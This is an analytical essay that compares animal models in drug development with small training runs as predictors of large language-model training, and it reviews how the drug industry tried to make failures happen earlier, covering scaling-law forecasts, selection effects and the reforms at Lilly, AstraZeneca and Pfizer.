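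Some mismatches between animal studies and human trials are biological. Moxonidine, an example from Filipova and colleagues, reaches the bloodstream almost completely in people (88% of an oral dose) but hardly at all in rats (5%). Other mismatches come from how researchers design experiments. They often test stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, while most patients are old and have other illnesses. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals received drugs after about 9.5 minutes and people after about 19.4, so a drug that works only in the first ten minutes would succeed in animals but reach patients too late.

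Weak design is also common. A researcher who knows which rats got the drug may unintentionally judge those rats to be healthier. Entwistle and colleagues found that only 34% of the studies they reviewed clearly kept this information from the people assessing the results, and only 18% clearly used a sound random method to assign animals to groups. Most of the remaining papers gave too little detail to tell, so actual practice may have been better. Reporting has improved slowly. In Danish animal studies, the share that mentioned randomisation rose from 24% in 2009 to 41% in 2018.

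Small samples are most misleading when combined with publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones. *Lost in translation?*, an article on animal research and precision medicine, notes that many animal studies were too small to be conclusive. Suppose 40 laboratories each run a small study of a useless drug, with a 2.5% chance of a falsely favourable result. On average, one laboratory will get such a result, and if only that laboratory publishes, all the published evidence will favour the drug.

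The literature on acute injury is similar. Entwistle and colleagues planned to exclude animal studies with negative results, but of the 1,423 papers they read in full, they excluded none for that reason. Even a large number of promising animal studies did not guarantee success in people. Progesterone for brain injury appeared in 12 of their animal studies, half of which they linked to human trials. It then failed in two Phase III trials with about 2,000 patients in total.

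Measured benefits tend to shrink as testing goes on. Ineichen and colleagues describe a comparison of 37 stroke treatments across 209 animal studies, 75 early clinical trials and 50 Phase III trials, in which the benefit fell at each step. For an oncolytic virus, which infects and kills cancer cells, they give tumour regression rates of 80 to 100% in animals and 0 to 24% in people, with smaller effects in the more rigorous studies.

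Sueur, who opposes animal testing, argues in *The 5% Problem* (2026) that such findings are evidence that better animal studies will not solve the problem. Sueur reasons that if poor quality were to blame, careful studies would predict human results better, but instead they show smaller effects. However, a smaller effect can be a better prediction. If a careful study finds no benefit from a drug that would have failed in people, it spares the sponsor a trial. Judging whether rigour helps would require comparing how well careful and careless studies rank the same drugs, which the size of the effect does not show.

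### The case for animal models

Sueur read 86 works that cite the 5% figure and classed ten as defences of animal research. All ten defend it only for particular fields or purposes. Some concern critical illness, in which several organs fail together, a process researchers cannot yet reproduce in a dish. Others concern psychiatry or parts of the immune system. Lloyd, writing in *Nature*, argues that alternatives are not yet validated for every purpose and that the remedy is better animal studies, used more selectively alongside human-based methods. Sueur also accepts that a drug can fail to win approval for reasons such as funding or manufacturing, so the 5% figure does not directly measure how often animal results are misleading.

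Animal tests are also meant to protect the first human volunteers. Filipova and colleagues, in their reply to Groenen, quote figures from the IQ Consortium, a group of drug companies. Animal studies detected 48% of the harms that appeared in people, and correctly showed no harm in 84% of the cases where people had none. When animals showed no harm, people showed none 86% of the time.

The 86% is less impressive than it sounds, because the figures together imply that harm appeared in people in only about 20% of cases. Someone who ignored the animal results and always predicted safety would have been right about 80% of the time. Performance also varies with the kind of harm. *Pre-clinical animal models are poor predictors of human toxicities in phase 1* (Atkins, George and colleagues, 2020) compared animal results with early cancer trials and found poor agreement overall. Agreement was best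 for damage to the blood, which laboratories can measure objectively, while animals cannot report symptoms such as dizziness or fatigue. Some of the apparent disagreement may also come from the method of comparison. *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans* (Liu and Fan, 2026) notes that earlier studies counted a match only when the animal and human records used identical terms.

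The strongest defence of animal tests is statistical: these comparisons leave out the drugs that companies dropped after bad animal results, because nobody gave those drugs to people. This can make a useful test look almost worthless. If animal and human results had a correlation of 0.5 across all candidates (where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction), and companies took only the tenth with the best animal results into human trials, the correlation among those drugs would be about 0.23. It falls because the sample no longer includes the weakest candidates, which the test was best at separating from the rest. But Filipova and colleagues point out that, without human data on the rejected drugs, nobody can show that the rejections were right either.

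### How gates multiply the odds

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, built a mathematical model of this kind of selection. They wanted to explain why drug research had become so much more expensive while its laboratory tools had become enormously faster. In the model, research begins with A good candidates and U bad ones. Each gate passes some share of the good ones, the true-positive rate (TPR), and some share of the bad ones, the false-positive rate (FPR). After three gates,

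good ÷ bad = (A ÷ U) × (TPR₁ ÷ FPR₁) × (TPR₂ ÷ FPR₂) × (TPR₃ ÷ FPR₃).

The hypothetical Phase II in the previous section, for example, multiplied the ratio by 0.80 ÷ 0.14, or 5.7. Animal tests are a much weaker gate by the IQ Consortium's figures. They came back clean for 84% of harmless cases and 52% of harmful ones, so a clean result multiplies the odds of safety by only 1.6.

Because the ratios multiply, modest improvements at several gates combine into a large one. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is good, and three gates each pass 80% of the good candidates and 20% of the bad ones. Each gate improves the odds that a surviving candidate is good fourfold, so all three improve them 64-fold, leaving about 16 bad candidates for every good one. If each gate passed only 10% of the bad candidates, the odds would improve 512-fold, leaving about two bad candidates for every good one. In both cases,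 the three gates reject almost half of the good candidates.

The rates for a later gate apply only to candidates that passed the earlier ones. If two tests are wrong about the same candidates, the second adds little, because it passes most of what the first passed, good or bad. Agreement with an old mouse test therefore doesn't show that a new one is useful. Scannell and Bosley show that a second test can even lower the share of good candidates among the survivors if it closely resembles the first and has little relation to the final outcome.

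One good gate can also beat several mediocre ones. In an example from Scannell and Bosley where a tenth of the candidates are good, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 to the real outcome finds one good candidate for every 14 tested. Two tests with correlations of 0.7 find one for every 33, and three with correlations of 0.6 find one for every 70. The single test also leaves fewer bad candidates among the survivors.

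### A better test or more candidates

The correlations in that example measure predictive validity, which Scannell and Bosley define as how closely a test's ranking of candidates would match their ranking on the real outcome if samples were large. Their main finding is that predictive validity matters greatly when good candidates are rare. Across much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 increased the share of correct choices more than testing ten times as many candidates did. In some cases, a change of 0.1 can offset a 100-fold change in the number tested. They note that most people in drug discovery would consider a difference of 0.1 small or impossible to detect, whereas everyone notices a machine that works ten times as fast.

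A simpler case shows why. Suppose a company tests N candidates and develops only the one with the highest score. Scores and true quality both follow a bell curve, and both are measured in standard deviations from the average candidate. If the correlation between them is ρ, a candidate with a score of y has an expected true quality of ρ × y. The expected quality of the winner is therefore

ρ × (the expected highest of N random draws from a bell curve).

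That expected maximum grows very slowly. It is 2.51 for 100 candidates, 3.24 for 1,000, 3.85 for 10,000 and 4.38 for 100,000, because extreme values become rare so quickly. The correlation, in contrast, multiplies the whole result. The table gives the expected true quality of the winner:

| Correlation | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates | 100,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
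| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 1.16 | 1.32 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.19 |
| 0.6 | 1.50 | 1.94 | 2.31 | 2.63 |
| 0.65 | 1.63 | 2.11 | 2.50 | 2.85 |

A company that screens 1,000 candidates using a test whose results have a 0.5 correlation with quality can expect a winner of quality 1.62. Screening only 100 candidates using a test with a correlation of 0.65 gives about the same result, 1.63, so the company could pay up to ten times as much per candidate for the better test.

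Improving the test has the greatest advantage over testing more candidates when the existing test is poor. Starting from 1,000 candidates and a correlation of 0.2, testing 100 times as many raises the expected quality from 0.65 to 0.88. Raising the correlation to 0.3 gives 0.97 with no extra candidates. Having too few candidates also limits the result, since even a perfect test of only ten would give an average of 1.54.

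The formula also explains some of the shrinkage between animal and human results. With 1,000 candidates and a correlation of 0.5, the winner scores 3.24 on the test but averages 1.62 in reality. The advantage halves even if every experiment was honest and well run, because the highest score is usually due in part to luck or quirks of the test.

Real candidates may not follow a bell curve. Scannell and Bosley tried other distributions and mostly got similar results, but they warn that the numbers would differ in late clinical development, where good candidates are common. The same reasoning applies to other proxies, including small models trained in place of large ones, if someone can estimate the correlation.

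### Why repeating a test has limited value

A test is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, but a reliable test is not necessarily valid. A bathroom scale that always gives the same reading for the same person is reliable, but it is a poor guide to how fast that person can run.

Scannell and Bosley separate a test result into three parts. One reflects the outcome of interest, such as how well the drug would work in patients. Another is real but specific to the model, such as the drug's effect on a process that matters in young mice but not in old people. The last is random noise. Using more animals or repeating the experiment averages out the noise but not the model-specific part, which is the same every time.

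For example, suppose a mouse test with no noise would have a correlation of 0.5 with human results, and that half of the variation in a single run is noise. One run then has a correlation of 0.35. The average of four runs reaches 0.45, and the average of 100 runs reaches 0.498, but more runs can never raise it above 0.5. The first few repetitions are worth paying for, which is why very small animal studies are poor value, but after that the money would be better spent on a different test.

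Repeating an experiment under different conditions can raise its validity, which 100 identical runs cannot do. If a drug works in old animals as well as young ones, in several strains and in several laboratories, its success is less likely to depend on something peculiar to one set-up. Ineichen and colleagues cite evidence that drugs with this kind of record tend to do better in people.

Reliability and validity tend to go together across models, since a strong signal from the disease improves both. Scannell and Bosley suspect that medicine has gradually used up the models that had such a signal. A model that predicts human results well leads to good treatments, which leave less reason to keep using it, so research moves on to diseases with worse models. Their hypothesis would explain how animal models could have been useful in the past and still have a dismal record on the diseases that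 remain.

A disease model's validity is also hard to measure where it matters most, because nobody can give people thousands of untested compounds to check how well results in mice predict results in people. Scannell and Bosley propose testing each model with standard collections of drugs whose human effects are known, which would at least show whether the model can pick out the ones that work. But this requires a disease that already has several effective drugs, and there is less demand for better models of such diseases.

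## How well do small training experiments predict large runs?

AI researchers can test how well small models predict large ones more directly than drug developers can test how well mice predict humans. They can train the same candidates at small and large sizes and compare the results. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026, though their "large" models were mostly far smaller than frontier ones.

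A lab can use small runs to predict a large model's loss, its scores on tasks, and which of two recipes (combinations of data, model design and training settings) will do better at full size. The same small runs can predict one of these well and another badly.

### Choosing between datasets

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model, judged by average score on ten question-answering tests. Models with 150 million parameters picked the right dataset in about 80% of the 300 pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Each of these small runs used about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run.

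This share can be converted into a correlation. If results follow a bell curve and the correlation between small and large scale is ρ, the share of pairs that the small models rank correctly is

½ + arcsin(ρ) ÷ π.

Getting 80% of pairs right therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81. A proxy with a correlation of 0.5, like the hypothetical mouse test in the previous section, would get 67% of pairs right.

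The 80% is an average, and accuracy varied widely between tests. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the better dataset could be identified from small models trained with about 1/100,000 of the large run's compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the comparison was noticeably better than guessing only when it used partly trained versions of the billion-parameter models themselves.

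Some choices between datasets are easier to predict from small runs. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) fitted a statistical model to 512 runs, each with 1 million parameters and a different mixture of data, and used it to rank 64 mixtures at 1 billion parameters. The predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.975 with the true ranking and put 94% of pairs in the right order. Changing a mixture's proportions probably has a smoother effect than switching to a different dataset.

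A lab can also improve a proxy without making it larger, by lowering the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) drew on more than 20,000 training runs and compared different rates. At the usual rates, small models' rankings of datasets had a correlation below 0.75 with the large model's. At much lower rates, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three types of small model. By the previous section's formula, a team using the weaker proxy would need to test almost six times as many candidates to do as well as a team choosing among 100 with the stronger one.

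### Predicting task scores

Labs often forecast task scores from loss, assuming that a model that predicts text better will also do better at tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores jumped suddenly, got worse as loss improved, or were too noisy to show a clear trend.

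Measuring loss on a different text can also reverse a conclusion. The earlier study had trained models on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, RedPajama looked like the better training data when the researchers measured loss on C4, but C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code. Results also varied between studies, with CommonsenseQA scores rising and falling in one set of models but following a clean curve in another. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better measurement methods may solve some of these problems.

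One such problem is that a test score can hide progress. If the probability a model assigns to the correct answer rises from 10% to 30%, but it still assigns 40% to a wrong answer, its score does not change. *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the documentation for a model from Marin, an open AI development project, reports that scores stayed near chance in runs below about 10²¹ arithmetic operations, even while the underlying probabilities improved steadily. The Marin team therefore forecasts the probabilities and then converts them into scores using a curve fitted to other models.

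Magnusson and colleagues found that with the same substitution, they could use small models to pick the better dataset for two coding tests about 80% of the time, up from little better than guessing. The substitution did not help with two common maths tests, and for some tasks its advantage disappeared as the small models approached the size of the large ones.

Loss is a better guide to ability when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that models with equal pretraining loss then tend to have similar abilities, even if their designs differ. But labs often change their data, and later training can add abilities without affecting pretraining loss, as it did in the three Claude models described earlier. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) suggests that averaging the loss over a text also hides useful changes in how well a model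 predicts particular words.

### Predicting the loss

Loss is much easier to predict. The Marin team trained a series of models with a single recipe, fitted a scaling law to the smaller ones, and recorded a forecast of the largest model's final loss before training it. That model had 25 billion parameters and took 10²³ operations to train, about 300 times as many as the largest run used to make the forecast. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss.

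Forecast accuracy depends on the method. *Meta Models* (2026) compared several ways of predicting the loss of the seven largest runs in the series from 81 smaller ones. It gives errors in nats, a standard unit of loss. An improvement of 0.01 nats raises the probability that a model gives to the correct next word by about 1%, for example from 50% to 50.5%. Marin's own forecasts were off by an average of 0.018 nats, and a standard scaling law was off by 0.149. The most accurate method, which used a neural network to correct the standard curve, was off by 0.009 on average. Its error on the largest run was 0.032, about six times its error on the runs with 10²¹ operations.

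All these models shared a training recipe, which made predicting their results easier. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites several studies in which scaling laws held only while the mix of training data stayed the same.

Poor training settings can also hide a scaling law. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, which many researchers consider too small to be reliable, and tested them on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 combinations, a curve appeared but predicted the larger models poorly, and with 256 it predicted them accurately.

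Small models need this extra tuning because fewer settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore include at least one good combination 28% of the time at the smaller size and 73% of the time at the larger. If a team tries only four combinations for each recipe, the differences it measures may depend more on which recipe happened to get good settings than on which recipe is better.

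Even well-tuned curves become unreliable far from the data they were fitted to. When the researchers fitted curves to separate samples of small runs, the curves agreed near the measured sizes but diverged beyond them. Each curve gave a different estimate of the loss that would remain no matter how large the model became.

### When the small-scale winner loses

The ranking of two training settings can reverse even between two small models. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examined how many times to repeat a limited dataset. On text derived from Wikipedia, a model with 35 million parameters did better with 36 repetitions than with 24. A model with 80 million parameters did better with 24, by 0.139 nats, perhaps because larger models memorise repeated text more easily.

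The ranking of two options reverses in a larger model if the gap between them shrinks by more than its size in the smaller model. Rerunning the small experiment measures the original gap more precisely but doesn't show how it will change. Options that are close together are even harder to rank. At 80 million parameters, 16 repetitions were only 0.008 nats worse than 24, so a forecast with Marin's average error of 0.018 nats could easily put them in the wrong order.

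Small experiments can also identify the better method but overestimate its advantage. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen and Hall, 2025) compared ten optimisers, the algorithms that update a model's parameters during training. The fastest, including Muon, trained models with 100 million parameters 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice, but models with 1.2 billion parameters only 1.1 times as fast. A lab that relied on the 100-million-parameter result would expect to save 29% of its compute on the larger model, but would save 9%.

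In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with either the Muon or the AdamW optimiser, then fine-tuned them (trained them further on a narrower dataset). Muon always produced the lower pretraining loss, but with enough pretraining data, the AdamW models did better after fine-tuning, judged by how much they learned and how much they forgot.

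The amount of data at which this reversal happened depended on model size. For one maths dataset, it was 320 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter at 30 million parameters, but 10 at 600 million. At about 20 tokens per parameter, a common guideline for efficient pretraining, experiments on the smallest models would favour Muon, while the largest models in the study did better with AdamW. Pretraining loss would not have shown the reversal at any size.

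Lourie, Cho and colleagues tested whether small experiments could guide one architecture choice, where to place the normalisation layers that keep a language model's internal numbers in a stable range. Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle on placing these layers before each processing step instead of after it. Experiments on models with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters pointed to the same answer, using about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs.

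The extrapolated curves alone would not have settled the question. Placing the layers afterwards eventually did better, at sizes the researchers had not tested, when they let each design have its own minimum loss, but not when they assumed a shared minimum. They preferred the "before" design because it was easier to tune and did better at the sizes they had measured. But they already knew the accepted answer, so the result is weaker evidence than a successful forecast.

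In reinforcement learning, researchers can use the start of a run to predict the rest. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of maths problems a model solved. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of one run closely predicted its results up to 100,000. With a larger model, they predicted results at 45,000 chip-hours from the first 16,000. These extrapolations are much shorter than Marin's, and they require paying for a third to a half of the run first.

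Fitting a curve to small experiments is still useful, because the method that is ahead early on may have a lower ceiling, and the curve separates how quickly a method improves from how far it can go. For example, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61% of problems solved. But the curve works only if training remains stable, and some options the team tried became unstable beyond about 4,000 chip-hours.

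### Why rankings cross

Two recipes can follow perfectly regular scaling laws and still change places. Suppose C is compute as a multiple of the small run, and the losses are

Recipe A: 1.8 + 1.2 ÷ C^0.10

Recipe B: 1.8 + 1.3 ÷ C^0.12

Both recipes have a minimum loss of 1.8. Recipe B starts further above it but approaches it faster.

| Compute | Loss with A | Loss with B | Better recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
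| 1 | 3.000 | 3.100 | A, by 0.100 |
| 10 | 2.753 | 2.786 | A, by 0.033 |
| 100 | 2.557 | 2.548 | B, by 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 2.401 | 2.367 | B, by 0.034 |

The curves cross at about 55 times the small run's compute. Real recipes can behave like this when a design has built-in assumptions about language. Such assumptions help a small model that couldn't learn the patterns itself, but they may hold back a large model that could have learned something better.

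A lab that tested both recipes at the small run's compute and at 10 times that amount would see A's lead shrink by two-thirds and might suspect that B would eventually overtake A. It would have more trouble predicting how much compute that would take. Even if the lab knew the minimum loss exactly, an error of only 0.01 in B's loss in the larger test could move the predicted crossover to anywhere from 27 to 170 times the small run's compute.

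This may be why curve fitting did not help Magnusson and colleagues choose datasets. They tried eight kinds of scaling law, and none made better choices than ranking the datasets at a single model size with the same compute. Fitting a curve can show that one dataset will overtake another at a larger size, which a single-size ranking cannot, but the fit adds errors of its own.

### Faults that appear only at scale

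A scaling law's prediction also depends on training still working at the larger scale. The chips must still represent the numbers inside the network accurately enough, and the optimiser must stay stable over a longer run. The data must contain patterns that the model hasn't yet learned, and the software must coordinate many more chips without errors. A small experiment can test these conditions only at its own scale.

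In May 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, which includes an unnamed person's account of why large runs fail. One fault affects models made up partly of "experts", sub-networks that each process only some of the tokens. Normally each token goes to the experts that suit it best, which can overload some experts and leave others idle. Under an alternative called expert choice, each expert selects which tokens it processes, which divides the work evenly.

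An expert may reject the fifth word of a passage because it ranks the ninth higher. How the model handles the fifth word then gives a faint clue about the ninth, which the model is supposed to predict from earlier words alone. The clue disappears when the model writes text for a user, because the ninth word doesn't exist yet. A small model may be unable to use the clue, while a large one learns to depend on it. The leak would lower the training loss and so look like an improvement.

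A similar leak can occur when overloaded experts skip the tokens that suit them least, because a later token can displace an earlier one. Patel repeats rumours that such leaks affected Meta's Llama 4 and Google's Gemini 2 Pro, but gives no evidence.

Rounding errors can also grow with scale. FP16, a 16-bit number format, cannot represent odd whole numbers above 2,048, so adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048 again. A program that adds 1 ten thousand times therefore stops at 2,048, about a fifth of the right answer. (Patel's notes give the limit as 1,024, but FP16 can represent 1,025.) A test with only 1,000 additions would give the right answer, so it would not reveal the error. Training combines huge numbers of small adjustments from many chips, and Patel reports, again second-hand, that a fault of this kind disrupted the original training of GPT-4.

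Whether such errors share a direction matters more than their size. Ten thousand errors of 0.5 that are equally likely to be positive or negative typically add up to about 50, because most of them cancel. If they all have the same sign, they add up to 5,000.

Other faults depend on how long a run lasts. Marin trained a model with 32 billion parameters, largely reusing a recipe that had worked at 8 billion. Short trials at 22 and 70 billion had gone smoothly, according to Marin's log of the incident, but the loss began to spike around 70,000 steps into the full run. The 70-billion model was more than twice the size of the final one, so the problem probably didn't appear in its trial because the trial was too short.

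The team added QK-norm, a normalisation step that stabilises part of the network, and continued training from the existing model. The spikes stopped, and the loss returned to its expected course within about 10 billion tokens, according to the Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). During the final phase of training, the team then found contamination from a maths dataset and a flaw in how the software shuffled the data. They fixed both and repeated that phase.

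*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports that models with 6, 26 and 400 billion parameters all finished training without a spike in loss. But smooth training does not rule out a hidden leak or a steady rounding error. Patel's contact expects new faults to appear at each new scale, even after labs have fixed the familiar ones.

### Small models compared with mice

A small language model is much more like a large one than a mouse is like a person. The two models can have the same basic design and be trained on the same text and task. A lab can also train a series of increasingly large models and track the trend, whereas drug developers have no series of animals that become steadily more like a human patient. This helps explain how Marin could forecast loss so accurately.

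Unlike drug developers, AI researchers can also check whether they were right to reject an option. Magnusson and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on each dataset, including those that had done badly at small scale. The whole project used about 820,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* argues that only larger experiments can establish whether small-scale results hold at larger scale.

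At the frontier, such checks become too expensive. The largest *DataDecide* runs used about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, so a run with 10²⁶ would be roughly 140,000 times larger. Even Marin's largest run would be 1,000 times smaller than that. The 80% success rate applies to a roughly 50-fold increase in compute, and it may not hold for a larger increase or a different kind of choice. Like drug developers, a lab that trains only its most promising recipes at full size also doesn't find out whether the rejected ones would have worked.

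In both fields, choosing the candidate with the best result tends to overstate how good it is. Magnusson and colleagues found that, at 1 billion parameters, repeated runs of the same recipe had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. If a lab ran 25 equally good recipes once each with that much noise, the best would appear to be about 3.9 points above average. Averaging three runs of each recipe would reduce this false advantage to 2.3 points. Rerunning the winner would give an estimate unaffected by the original luck, but that estimate would still include any advantage that exists only in small models.

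A better proxy reduces the problem. With a correlation of 0.81, the winner should keep about four-fifths of its apparent advantage at the larger size, measured in standard deviations. But an AI lab usually combines many winning changes in one run, while a drug developer generally tests one compound at a time. Suppose a lab adopts ten changes that each seem to make training 5% more efficient but actually make it 4% more efficient. If their effects multiply, the lab will expect a gain of 63% and get 48%. Small faults in those changes can also accumulate, which is why Patel's contact stressed the need for a disciplined process for combining them.

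## Did the drug industry's attempts to fail early make research more productive?

Drug companies have spent more than twenty years trying to identify failures before the expensive trials begin. Three of the largest, Eli Lilly, AstraZeneca and Pfizer, each introduced reforms to do this and reported large gains. The gains were probably partly real, but none of the companies had a proper control group, and most of the best-known figures come from the companies themselves.

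### Eroom's law

The inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug roughly doubled every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a hundredfold increase. Scannell, in an essay for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, describes the same trend as a hundredfold fall in drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending. Scannell and colleagues named it Eroom's law in 2012. "Eroom" is "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

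Failed drugs account for most of the cost of each new drug, so a company can reduce that cost by running cheaper trials, failing less often, or having the same failures sooner, when they cost less.

### Quick win, fast fail

Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly argued for earlier failure in *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010). *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* gives the success rates they used: 51% for discovery, 69% for preclinical testing, 12.8% for clinical trials and 91% for regulatory review. Multiplied together, these give an overall success rate of 4.1%, or about 24 projects for each new drug. Paul and colleagues calculated that the Phase II success rate had an especially large effect on cost, and that raising it from 34% to 50% would make each new drug about a quarter cheaper.

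The "quick win, fast fail" proposal was to spend more on small proof-of-concept trials, which look for early signs that a drug works in people. Weak drugs would then fail before the larger Phase II and Phase III trials, and the company would spend the savings on finding better candidates. *Torching the Haystack* (2013) also modelled fast failure and found that it reduced cost and time to market.

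Such savings depend on what the modeller assumes about the early test. The table below adds a proof-of-concept test to the earlier hypothetical Phase II example, in which 230 of every 1,000 drugs work. Its figures are based on DiMasi and colleagues' costs for the three phases and on the assumption that the new test's errors are unrelated to those of the later trials.

| Price of added test | Effective drugs passed | Ineffective drugs passed | Phase II success rate | Approvals per 1,000 drugs | Cost per approval |
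|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | | | 29% | 152 | $1.19 billion |
| $10 million | 90% | 30% | 45% | 136 | $0.99 billion |
| $30 million | 90% | 30% | 45% | 136 | $1.14 billion |
| $10 million | 90% | 50% | 37% | 136 | $1.09 billion |
| $10 million | 70% | 30% | 41% | 106 | $1.16 billion |

A cheap, accurate test cuts the cost per approval by 17%. Most of that saving disappears if the test costs three times as much, or if it rejects 30% of effective drugs instead of 10%. The Phase II success rate still rises sharply in all three cases, so a company could report a much better rate while saving very little.

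The early test also has to reject enough candidates to pay for itself. Harvard Business Review's *A More Rational Approach to New-Product Development* (2008) estimates that about 20% of drugs survive early development and that the late stage costs about ten times as much per drug. At those rates, testing 100 drugs and developing the survivors costs as much as 30 late-stage programmes. If 80% survived, it would cost as much as 90, so the early stage would save little and would delay the good drugs. The article therefore advises against a separate early stage in fields such as software and mobile phones, where most projects are technically likely to succeed.

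### Lilly's Chorus unit

Lilly had started testing the idea in 2001, when it set up an independent unit called Chorus. Chorus took each drug candidate as far as proof of concept, then recommended that Lilly continue or stop. It had 24 staff and spent 80% of its budget on outside experts and contractors, so it had no large workforce to keep busy.

Chorus's managers chose experiments by how much the result would raise or lower a drug's estimated chance of reaching the market. They revised their plans weekly or even daily as data came in. Longman explained in the trade magazine *In Vivo* that Chorus also skipped much of the work needed before large trials but not for proof of concept. For example, it could test a drug made by a process unsuitable for mass production.

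According to Harvard Business Review, Chorus worked at almost twice the speed of Lilly's standard process and at less than a third of the cost. By the end of 2007, it had finished evaluating seven drugs and recommended four of them. Pharmafile, a trade news site, later reported results for 17 drugs, six of them positive. By then, Lilly claimed that Chorus reached decisions about 12 months earlier than the usual industry model, at about half the cost. Owens, Raddad and colleagues (2015) also reported substantial savings in time and money compared with traditional development in *A decade of innovation in pharmaceutical R&D*.

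These comparisons are hard to interpret because Lilly did not assign drugs to Chorus at random. The unit may have received drugs that were easier to test or that another team had already studied for years. Some of the savings come from postponing work that Lilly still has to pay for when a drug succeeds. A positive proof of concept is also only an intermediate result, so a fair test would compare the cost per approved drug, including everything Lilly spent after Chorus had finished.

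### AstraZeneca's five Rs and Pfizer's three pillars

AstraZeneca began by reviewing its own failures. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) examined the company's small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010 and identified five things a project needs: the right target, tissue, safety, patient and commercial potential. The company had already adopted this "5R" framework in 2011. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) notes that AstraZeneca had previously brought more drugs into late development than the industry average, but more of them had failed there.

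In 2018, AstraZeneca reported that 19% of its candidates made it to the end of Phase III in 2012–2016, up from 4% in 2005–2010, according to BioCentury's *AstraZeneca says 5R framework increased productivity* (2018). The company called this a more than fourfold improvement in productivity. The Pharma Letter's *AstraZeneca boasts of quadrupling of R&D productivity at biotech unit* (2018) notes that the report was "in-house authored". The success rate also doesn't measure how much the company spent or how many drugs it produced.

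In *Can the flow of medicines be improved?*, Morgan, Van Der Graaf and colleagues (2012) reviewed 44 Pfizer programmes that reached a Phase II decision between 2005 and 2009. They found that most of the failures were due to lack of efficacy, but in 43% of cases they could not tell whether the trial had properly tested the idea behind the drug. If a drug never reached the diseased tissue, its failure does not show whether hitting the target would have helped.

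The researchers therefore recommended checking three "pillars": that the drug reaches the tissue where it should act, binds to its target, and has the expected biological effect as a result. This requires biomarkers, which are measurable signs of what a drug is doing in the body. *Pharmacodynamic Biomarkers for Emerging LRRK2 Therapeutics* reports that, in several large companies' reviews, biomarkers were the most common difference between successful and failed efforts.

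Pfizer's success rates then rose, as Fierce Biotech's *Pfizer reports big jump in clinical trial success rate* shows:

| Pfizer's success rate | Through 2015 | Through 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 48% | 48% |
| Phase II | 15% | 52% |
| Phase III | 70% | 85% |
| First human trial to approval | 5% | 21% |

In both columns, the overall rate is the product of the three phase rates. Most of the gain came from Phase II, since improvement in that phase alone would have raised the overall rate to about 17%.

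Pfizer had reported an overall rate of 9% through 2019. An average covering several years should change slowly, so a jump from 9% to 21% in a single year suggests that a few decisions had a large effect or that Pfizer changed its method. Most of the gain lasted, as Pfizer's *Breaking Industry Standards with Lightspeed* gives an overall rate of 18% at the end of 2022.

### How much of the gain did the reforms cause?

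The timing casts some doubt on AstraZeneca's claim. A drug typically takes eight to ten years to get from its first human trial to approval, so many of the drugs that finished Phase III between 2012 and 2016 must have entered human trials before the 5R framework existed. The framework could have helped AstraZeneca decide which of those drugs to continue, but it could not have improved the choice of their targets.

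AstraZeneca also changed many things at once. Filipova and colleagues list target validation, dose modelling, biomarkers, patient selection, safety assessment and lab-grown human tissue. Even if the changes worked as a whole, the 19% figure does not show which ones mattered.

Regression to the mean is another possible cause. Companies tend to reform after an unusually bad period, which would probably be followed by a better one anyway. Wu, Fernando and colleagues (2020), in *Reviving an R&D pipeline*, acknowledge that Pfizer's productivity had fallen even more sharply than its peers' in the early 2010s.

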